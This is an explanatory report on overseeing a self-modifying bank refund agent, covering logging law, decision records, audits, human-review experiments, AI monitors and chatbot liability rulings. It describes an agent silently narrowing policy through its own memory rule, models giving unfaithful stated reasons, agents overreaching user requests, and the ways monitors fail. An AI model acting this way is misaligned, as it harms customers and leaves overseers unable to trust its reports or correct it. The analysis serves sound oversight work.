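From December 2027, the AI Act will require logs for high-risk uses such as lending. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. A lending agent that writes its own rules is modified through changes to its memory, so the provider would need to log those edits as well as the loan decisions.

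The EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a lending system must work out which events to log. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers and requires financial institutions to keep the logs with the documentation they already maintain under financial services law. Data protection law can shorten or lengthen the period.

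| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to and from customers (Rule 17a-4) | Brokers | Three years |
| Procedures manuals, with revisions (Rule 17a-4) | Brokers | Three years after last use |
| Reports on unusual account activity (Rule 17a-4) | Brokers | 18 months |
| Consumer credit applications and the information used to judge them (Regulation B) | US lenders | 25 months after notice of the decision |
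| Evidence of compliance with the rules on card billing errors (Regulation Z) | US card issuers | Two years |
| Automatic logs of high-risk AI (AI Act) | EU providers and deployers | Six months, or longer if the purpose requires it |

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for lending, because a refused applicant may not suspect discrimination until a year later, when she hears that a friend in similar circumstances got the loan. A bank that deleted its logs after six months would meet the minimum but be unable to answer her complaint, although other laws will often require it to keep them longer.

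### A decision record for one refused refund

A decision record is the stored facts that let a third party reconstruct one automated decision and the version of the agent that made it. No regulator prescribes one for card disputes, so the record below combines FINRA's suggestions with what earlier sections showed a bank would need.

On Tuesday 10 March a customer disputes a $60 charge from a streaming service and sends a screenshot of the cancellation confirmation page. The bank's approved policy requires "reasonable proof". The agent rejects the dispute because four days earlier it wrote itself a rule that only an email from the merchant counts as proof.

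| Field | What the bank stores for this refusal | The examiner's question |
|---|---|---|
| Customer facts used | The charge of 2 March, her statement that she cancelled on 20 February, the screenshot, no earlier disputes | What did the agent know about her, and did it overlook anything she sent? |
| Model and settings | The supplier's exact model identifier, the settings and the time of each call | Did the bank validate this model? |
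| Harness version | A fingerprint of the instructions, memory, tools and workflow in force at that moment, with a copy of each | Did the bank approve this version? |
| Documents retrieved | The policy page as it read that day, and every memory rule the agent retrieved, cited or not | Which rules did the agent have in front of it? |
| Tool calls | Searches of the account, the charge and past disputes, then a recorded refusal, with inputs, results and times | Did the agent stay within its authority, and do what it told her it had done? |
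| Rule applied | Memory rule 212: accept only a merchant's email as proof of cancellation | Does the approved policy support this refusal? |
| Reason given | The exact message she received | Did the bank tell her enough to challenge the decision? |
| Approver | None, because refusals under $500 need no approval | Who could have stopped it? |
| Change history | The agent wrote rule 212 on 6 March after one dispute, an automatic gate admitted it that night, and no person read it | Who changed the criteria, why, and who checked? |

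This looks like an ordinary refusal for lack of proof, but an examiner who has the rule and the change history can see within minutes that the agent narrowed the bank's policy. The bank can then search its records for every refusal that used rule 212 and write to the customers affected. If it had stored only conversations, it would have to reread all its subscription disputes since 6 March to find them.

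Software outside the agent should write every field of the record except the reason. If the agent reports which documents it consulted, it may omit one or name one it never opened, whereas the retrieval system can log exactly what it returned. The firm also has to keep copies of the fingerprinted texts, because a fingerprint can show that a text has changed but can't be used to recover the old version.

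Rule 17a-4 is a good standard for protecting records, even for firms it does not cover. Under the rule, a broker either stores records in a form nobody can rewrite or erase, or keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion that lets it recreate the original. A chained log like Akhtyamov's would make tampering visible, but the bank would still need a separate copy to recover deleted entries.

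These records take up little space, but they create a privacy risk because each one holds a customer's messages, documents and transactions, which makes the collection valuable to a thief. The bank can reduce the risk by linking to an account file it already protects instead of copying it, provided that the file keeps its earlier versions.

### Running the refusal again

Even with a complete record, the bank may be unable to repeat the decision. A model running on a supplier's servers can answer the same prompt differently even with its random sampling switched off. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one question to an open model 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different answers. They traced this mainly to the way servers process many users' requests together, since the number of requests in a batch slightly alters the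 arithmetic. When they rewrote the software to remove that effect, all 1,000 answers matched. A bank could do the same for a model it runs itself, though the model would run more slowly, but it would depend on the supplier to fix a rented one.

The 80 answers were identical for the first hundred or so tokens (word fragments), so different wording need not mean a different decision. The bank can check whether the refusal was typical of the March version by running that version on the same dispute 20 times. If it refuses 19 times, the refusal was typical. If it refuses 12 times, another customer with the same facts had a fair chance of getting her money back, and the bank has a consistency problem that the record of one decision would not show.

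An examiner can settle many questions without running anything. For example, the examiner can check whether rule 212 fits the approved policy by reading both texts. Rerunning the decision matters more when the examiner doubts that the rule caused it.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to be complete as well as sound, so a refusal letter that names one true cause and omits another is not faithful. The paper mainly warns against misplaced trust, because the reasoning a model writes before its answer can be persuasive even when it does not reflect how the model decided.

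Researchers often test models by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that an authority favours one answer, and checking whether the model follows the hint and mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies in which models often followed the hint but left it out of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, though both models are now old. In a dispute, a customer's remark that "your colleague already agreed to this" might similarly sway the agent without appearing in its stated reason.

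Planted hints are artificial, and other evidence is more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews work finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, although models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones on one type of hint. An agent's reasoning is probably more faithful when it has to compare dates and policies to resolve a dispute than when it makes a quick judgement about whether a customer seems honest.

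*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what that model will do in a related case, which is closer to what a refused customer needs. On average the explanations helped, but about 7% of those from leading models, and about 15% from two small ones, were so misleading that every predictor got the related case wrong. If the 7% held for a bank with 200 refusals a day, 14 customers a day would receive a misleading reason. The paper did not test refund disputes, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

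One of the misleading cases shows why a regulator might care. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and killing four women by acting. It did nothing, and its stated reason was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it acted. The stated principle sounds neutral, but it cannot have been the whole reason. An agent that refuses some customers "for lack of proof" and pays others who have the same evidence would look equally neutral in any single record.

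Explanations can also omit a cause without stating a false one. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson, and its reasoning never showed that it was overriding the request. A bank's agent may likewise follow the refund policy most banks have instead of the unusual one in its instructions, without showing this in its reasoning.

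Even a true reason can mislead a customer who tries to act on it. Suppose she had no valid proof and also missed the deadline, and either was enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when several sufficient causes coincide, no single one is necessary. A letter that mentions only the proof is accurate, but if she finds the proof and tries again, she will still be refused. The agent's own advice on what would have changed the result is not a reliable substitute, because the same article cites findings that models often mispredict what would change their own decisions, though larger models do better.

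The bank can test a reason for a refusal by removing it from what the agent sees and rerunning the dispute. For example, it can run the dispute on the saved March version of the agent, 20 times with rule 212 and 20 times without it. If the agent refuses 20 times with the rule and twice without it, the rule almost certainly caused the refusal. If it refuses every time either way, either something else caused the refusal or the rule and something else were each enough to cause it, and the bank must keep removing things until the outcome changes. This is easier when the agent stores what it learns in a readable memory rather than in its weights, because the bank can delete one rule and leave everything else unchanged. At 40 runs per case, a bank could afford to test complaints and a random sample of refusals.

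Using another language model to flag bad explanations is risky. Such judges agree with human raters on many tasks, but *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites evidence that they favour their own outputs and fluent answers that contain factual errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) proposes treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, rather than as an account of how the model reasoned. That seems the right way to treat the "reason given" field, which records what the bank told the customer. The other fields have to show whether that reason was true.

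### What auditors check, and on which date

Internal auditors check the dispute agent against the bank's policies and the law. They can ask for any record, but they report within the firm. External auditors usually work to a published standard. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, issued in December 2023. An accredited certification company checks whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, including a policy, named responsibilities, assessments of risk and impact, planned handling of changes, and internal audits. The standard's controls include keeping event logs, at least while a system is in use.

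The certificate covers how the organisation is managed and sets no limit on wrong decisions. A bank whose agent wrongly refused one customer in 20 could still be certified if it had procedures for detecting and handling the problem. The certificate also applies only to the scope written on it, which for a supplier may be a single product or division.

Suppliers of online services more often offer a SOC 2 report, which an independent accountant prepares under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report describes the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Neither type covers whether an agent interprets the bank's refund policy correctly,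 yet the UK survey found that most firms rely on vendors' assurances for their most important third-party systems.

A certificate becomes outdated quickly if the agent keeps changing. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates usually last three years, with a lighter audit every year. An agent that adopts 30 rules a week will adopt about 1,560 between annual audits, so the memory the auditor examined will no longer match the one in use. The same problem arises, to a lesser extent, when a supplier updates the model behind a fixed agent.

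Auditors can still usefully audit such an agent by checking its changes. From the change history, an auditor can draw 25 of the 1,560 rules and check that each passed its tests and that the right person approved it. Even if all 25 are clean, up to 11% of the rules, or about 170, could still have bypassed the process. A program can compare every rule now in memory with the gate's records and list any that has no matching approval, which gives a complete answer about whether the bank followed its procedure. Determining whether the 1,560 rules were good requires a separate test of outcomes.

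### What an audit law achieved for hiring tools

The best evidence on compulsory audits of automated decisions comes from New York City, though it concerns hiring, where the law and the incentives differ from those in banking. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the tool.

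The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one. Whether an audit is current depends on its date, so an employer could audit a tool in January, install a heavily altered version in February, and still appear to have a current audit until the following January.

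*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law.

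For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors and vendors largely decided for themselves. A bank that hired an auditor to check its self-modifying agent would face a similar problem, since no standard defines which changes to the agent's memory the auditor must examine.

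The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency had received only two complaints about such tools. This is weak evidence that companies were complying, because candidates rarely know that a tool has scored them, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about the law never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Agency officials said they lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the tools, but they had not consulted the city's own technology office.

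Banks face stronger enforcement than New York's employers do. Bank examiners visit without waiting for complaints and can demand records that no company would publish, whereas the city's law relied on websites. But a more careful review of the same companies found 17 cases instead of one, and a bank examiner who accepted a certificate without opening the change history could miss as much.

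## Tests of whether human review catches errors

Most safeguards that regulators and banks rely on depend at some point on a person to stop an agent's mistake. These include the legal right to human review and the Financial Stability Board's approval triggers. In the experiments most similar to a bank's approval queue, reviewers let through between a quarter and two thirds of the actions they should have stopped.

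### Professionals overseeing AI on loans and jobs

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the largest of these studies with working professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had repaid more or done more sums.

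A group of 460 professionals chose without help. Another 474 saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two AI groups which kind of AI they had.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. That bias disappeared with the fair AI. The discriminatory AI turned it into a bias against women and also pushed choices against Italians. The overseers knew that the AI could lead them to discriminate, but their oversight did not stop them from doing so.

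However, even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to accept it without enough checking. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and most of them would have earned more by always following it.

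The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything or who override in ways that point to a wider problem. Reviewers like those in the experiment would pass the first check because they often overrode the AI, but they overrode it in the wrong cases. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, a bank has to compare their decisions with known correct answers.

The stakes were low, since each loan was worth about €4. The AI was a conventional prediction model that graded applicants and took no actions. The professionals made their choices in the summer of 2023. In later interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Such guidance might help, but the experiment did not test it.

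### The older evidence, and what followed

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes 1999 work on aviation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. In 2019, Green and Chen asked people to assess defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the score made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports no gain in accuracy from the same experiment. In both accounts, people did not improve on the algorithm. *Man and machine* also describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates were no different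 from those of judges without the score.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do most of what the policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

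Later experiments mostly support him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports on a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they did so despite saying they distrusted AI.

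The teachers' task resembles an appeal against a refused refund, where a person has to notice that a machine was too strict. The teachers' deference seems to conflict with the bankers' aversion to advice, but effort may explain part of the difference. In the lending experiment, agreeing and disagreeing each took one click. On a bank's approval screen, a reviewer can usually approve with one click but has to give a written reason to reject, which probably encourages approval.

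### Approving an agent's actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tested human approval of an agent's actions. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to review 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that the request breaks the instruction.

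| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, with file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in one sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

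Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. The further gain from the one-sentence summary could be due to chance, because the estimated effect ranges from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

The hypothetical bank's dispute agent could mislead a reviewer in the same way. Under rule 212, which accepts only a merchant's email as proof of cancellation, its request would read "refuse, no email from merchant", and the file would contain no such email. The reviewer could spot the mistake only by checking the approved policy, so the screen has to show that policy and the customer's evidence as well as the agent's reason.

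A second experiment tested whether a model can help people by choosing which actions they see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no software background to supervise a personal agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

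People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a language model screened the actions first and passed ten of them to the person, including all seven excessive ones. People in that group blocked only 54% of the seven. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked about 40%. They set most rules to "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

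Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people approved the agent calling the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had requested it. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32% for people who approved everything and 40% for those with the model's help. A bank employee also has less freedom than these participants, who could allow extras on their own simulated account. The rates for a bank might therefore be lower, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to be close to zero.

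*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. When shown the usual long list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

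These experiments lasted minutes, and reviewers get worse with repetition. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to stop them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

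Errors are also much rarer in a bank than in an experiment where half the requests are harmful. Reviewers tune out when the AI is nearly always right, according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. Pay can make this worse. In a 2024 field experiment with 647 customer service workers, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba paid staff by volume for the chats its agent could handle, whether or not the agent handled them. Under such a scheme, a worker who corrects the agent spends time and earns nothing extra. The Financial Stability Board suggests measuring and rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions instead.

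### The workload at 500 actions a day

If the dispute agent proposes 500 actions a day and a reviewer needs three minutes to read the evidence for each, review takes 25 hours a day, the work of between three and four full-time employees. If the bank assigns one person with seven working hours, she has about 50 seconds per action. That is more time than the volunteers took in any of Hossain and colleagues' conditions, but they made only 12 decisions.

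The bank can review less, but each way of doing so misses different errors. The table below uses a hypothetical case in which ten of the 500 actions are wrong for unrelated reasons and a reviewer stops half of the wrong actions she sees. Fifty large actions account for half of the money. The agent also writes 30 rules a week, each of which takes ten minutes to review, and one bad rule would wrongly refuse ten customers with small claims every day.

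| Arrangement | Review time | Unrelated errors caught | The bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 25 hours a day | Five a day | Almost certain to surface on the first day |
| Check a random 5% of actions | 1¼ hours a day | One every four days | Surfaces after four or five days on average, when it has affected about 45 customers |
| Approve only the 50 largest actions | 2½ hours a day | One every two days, but these cases involve half the money | Never surfaces, because the claims are small |
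| Approve changes to the agent's rules | One hour per working day | None | An even chance of being blocked before it affects anyone |

Combining the random check with approval of rule changes takes about 2¼ hours a day and cuts the average number of customers harmed by a bad rule to about 22. This assumes that a reviewer who finds a wrongful refusal looks for the rule behind it. If she corrects only that case, the rule stays in force.

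Each shortcut also has a weakness that the table leaves out. The share of decisions sampled can shrink as volume grows. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* gives the example of an insurer whose AI goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the sample falls from 10% to 5%. The reviewers' work more than doubles, but the number of unread decisions still rises from 900 to 4,750. With a threshold, an agent that learns from rejections might learn that nobody questions a refund of $499. Small claims also go unreviewed, and wrongly refusing a poor customer $60 may do more harm than wrongly refusing a rich one $600.

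Another way to cut the queue is to approve a boundary once and let the agent act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that this reduced approval prompts in its coding tool by 84%. The same reduction at the bank would leave 80 actions, or four hours of review. But participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had been asked while staying within their permitted workspace. Similarly, an agent could stay within a refund limit and still pay a customer who didn't deserve the refund.

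Requiring human approval for every action can also block correct ones. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers rejected 14% of legitimate requests. If the bank's reviewers did the same, they would wrongly block about 69 of the day's 490 correct actions while stopping seven or eight wrong ones. Real reviewers would probably reject less often because they would see so few errors, but they would then also miss more errors.

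### Letting AI monitor AI

At the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025, firms said that AI agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. In June 2026, members of the Bank's AI Consortium, speaking for themselves and not their employers, said that firms widely rely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical in all contexts, according to the minutes. As an alternative, they suggested more testing, such as wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected inputs to see how its system responds. Regulators have made similar concessions. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, for example, does not require a person to approve every action.

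The Financial Stability Board's June draft proposed that AI should do part of the monitoring and alert people when something looks wrong. The reason, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, is that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them, so a person cannot follow every step. The article adds that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

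The strongest evidence for automated monitoring comes from a program built by Hossain and colleagues that is not a language model. It records what the agent does, tracks which data went into each file, and compares the effect of the next action with the user's instructions. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. When the program could also block actions, two agents carried out 13 harmful actions in 240 attacks, down from 110, and completed eight fewer of 240 legitimate tasks.

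At those rates, if the monitor sent every alarm and every uncertain case to a person, she would see about 38 of the 500 actions in the bank's queue, including nine of the ten wrong ones, and would need less than two hours. She would also have fewer chances to block a correct action by mistake. However, the tests used scripted attacks and assumed complete records. With some records withheld, the monitor caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 86% with complete records.

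The evidence for language models as monitors is thinner. In Yan's experiment the model flagged all seven excessive actions, but a monitor that usually misses a third of such actions could also flag all seven. The model also wrongly flagged three of the 11 actions that the task required. At that rate the bank's reviewer would still have more than seven hours of work a day.

Yan also tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences, so that a user could forbid, for example, all tools that delete things. It missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, its labels for what the tool did varied between runs for five of them. A bank therefore could not assume that a monitor that caught one wrongful refusal would catch an identical one later.

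Even a perfect monitor would not stop every violation if a person still made the final decision, as the 46% approval rate in Yan's experiment shows. The bank could let the monitor block clear violations and send only uncertain cases to an employee, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. This arrangement suits rules that software can check, such as a refund limit, much better than judgements about whether a customer's evidence is reasonable.

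The Financial Stability Board's draft states that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. In practice, the bank has to treat the monitor as another system with a named owner, a validated version and change control. The owner should not be the head of card services, who benefits when the agent settles cases without interruption. If the agent and the monitor run on the same supplier's model, one update from that supplier could alter both.

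Letting the monitor learn from its reviewers would also be risky. The Financial Stability Board suggests using records of human overrides to improve AI systems. But if reviewers approve nearly half of the bad actions the monitor flags, it will learn to stop flagging them. If they override to suit their own preferences, as the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study did, it will learn those preferences.

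A bank can test both the monitor and the reviewers by planting errors. Over a month, it could plant 60 disputes in the queue whose proposals are known to be wrong, without affecting real customers, and count how many the monitor and the reviewers each catch. Sixty cases are enough to estimate each catch rate to within about 13 percentage points. The planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find.

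### Approving each action or each change

None of these experiments tested people who approve an agent's changes to itself, so the comparison rests on less direct evidence. The closest practical example is a large bank described by The Asian Banker, where an agent proposes fraud detection rules and analysts review and approve each one before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year. The example shows that people can approve every rule change even where systems monitor 80 million signals a day, too many for any team to review individually. The figures do not show how many bad rules the analysts stopped, or how much of the fall in losses came from the agent.

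Software engineers also approve changes, and the evidence on whether this works is similarly inconclusive. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared code changes that projects had accepted from agents and from people. A smaller share of the agents' changes later proved to have introduced bugs, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four stages of the projects' development. Reviewers may have caught the agents' worst mistakes, or people may have given the agents easier work.

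Human approval of changes is most justified for errors that repeat. One bad rule can affect hundreds of customers, and a reviewer can protect all of them by spending ten minutes to block it. But a sensible correction can break cases that used to work, as many did in the tests by Tayebati and colleagues, and a reviewer could hardly predict this from reading the rule. She also needs to see the results of replaying old disputes under the new rule.

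Approving each action is better than reviewing changes to the agent for catching errors specific to one case, such as a misread date or an instruction planted by a customer. Changes to the agent don't cause these errors, so someone reviewing only the changes would never see them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise an agent while it works, because developers cannot list every possible failure in advance and checking outputs alone misses errors.

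| Kind of error | Check that the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| A bad rule that affects many customers | Approval of the change, with replay results |
| A mistake in one case that is large or hard to reverse | Approval of the action, on a screen that shows the policy and the evidence |
| Small, unrelated mistakes | A random sample, to measure how often they happen |
| A forbidden result built up over several permitted steps | Software that tracks the steps and can block the last one |
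| Many small edits that do harm together | Comparison with the last validated version |
| An update to the supplier's model | Regular test questions, because the agent has changed nothing that a person could approve |

If the agent wrote 30 rules a day instead of 30 a week, the reviewer would spend five hours a day reading them and would probably become careless, as people do with long queues. A bank that relies on her judgement should therefore limit how many rules the agent may propose.

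## Court rulings, penalties and public failures

Some mistakes get past reviewers and admission gates and reach customers, and a few lead to a court ruling, a regulator's order or a news story. Every ruling and order below held the firm that ran the system responsible, even where a contractor had built it. None of the cases is known to involve an agent that modified itself.

### Chatbots that gave false answers

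In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but the answer linked to an airline web page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the application. An employee later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

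Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, a description people often wrongly attribute to the airline. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

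The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A firm could pass that test by showing how it had checked its chatbot, but Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so it is unknown whether a language model wrote the answer or whether the chatbot had changed before Moffatt asked. If the hypothetical bank's dispute agent told a customer the wrong deadline, the bank would have a better defence because it could produce the validation report for that version of the agent. That defence would fail if the agent had written the deadline into its own memory the night before, because no validation report would cover the change.

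A German court went further in May 2026. Aesthetify is a cosmetic clinic whose managing directors appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website answered three questions by calling them specialists, under three different titles. Neither has completed specialist training, and two of the titles do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued and has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The clinic offered several defences:

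| The clinic's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The chatbot works autonomously, so its answers are not the clinic's acts | The clinic chose to use it and set the limits within which it works |
| Nobody can tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards caused the answer | The cause of a single answer does not matter |
| A contractor built it, using only accurate texts from the clinic | The clinic answers for its contractor |
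| Consumers know that chatbots make mistakes | Many trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted |

The judgment extends this to learning algorithms, whose statements count as the operator's own commercial acts because the operator puts the system into operation and has enough influence over it. The judges inferred that influence partly from how quickly the clinic fixed the chatbot. After the association's warning letter, the clinic switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that suppresses the German word for "specialist".

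A bank might argue that it had no such influence over a rule its self-modifying agent wrote for itself. The argument would probably fail, since the bank switched the learning on and can delete the rule. It would also be awkward to make in public, because the bank's supervisor expects it to control the agent.

The clinic had to pay €260 for the warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. The court also threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each further culpable violation. An agent that edits its own instructions could cause such a violation by accident, for example by deleting the line about neutral answers while tidying its prompt. Models that rewrote airline and retail policies similarly dropped unusual rules. The filter would then be the clinic's only protection against a fine, and it would help only if the agent could not edit it too.

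The judges did not decide whether a firm is also liable when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions. A bank's agent would often face such questions. The judges also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In June, CMS's case summary (2026) listed the ruling as not final.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will hold a chatbot's statements to the same standards as a fixed web page. Other German courts have reached similar results under different laws. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up. Without these rulings, the first two decisions would be weak evidence of a trend, since the Canadian one came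 from a small claims tribunal, which does not bind other courts.

On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protection for hosts and search engines. A bank's dispute agent could similarly harm someone other than its user by falsely telling a cardholder that a merchant is known for fraud, and the merchant might then have its own claim.

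### Penalties for automated money decisions

Hello Digit ran a savings app that charged $5 a month. Its algorithm studied a customer's checking account, decided how much she could spare and moved that amount into savings. The company promised never to transfer more than a customer could afford and to reimburse her for any overdraft the tool caused. According to the CFPB, the tool routinely caused overdrafts. The company received daily complaints about them and nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement from 2017 onwards, many of which it refused.

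In *Hello Digit, LLC*, the CFPB's order of 10 August 2022 imposed a $2.7 million penalty and required the company to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose reimbursement requests it had refused. The penalty was about 40 times the minimum redress. The CFPB penalized the company for deception because it broke its promises about overdrafts, reimbursement and the interest on customers' savings. A case against the same algorithm without those promises would have required a different legal theory. A bank that advertises its agent as accurate takes on the same risk of a deception claim.

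The Bureau called the algorithm faulty but did not publicly explain why it misjudged what customers could afford or say whether the company had altered it. The case does show that plentiful feedback is not enough to correct a system, because Hello Digit heard about the same mistake every day for years.

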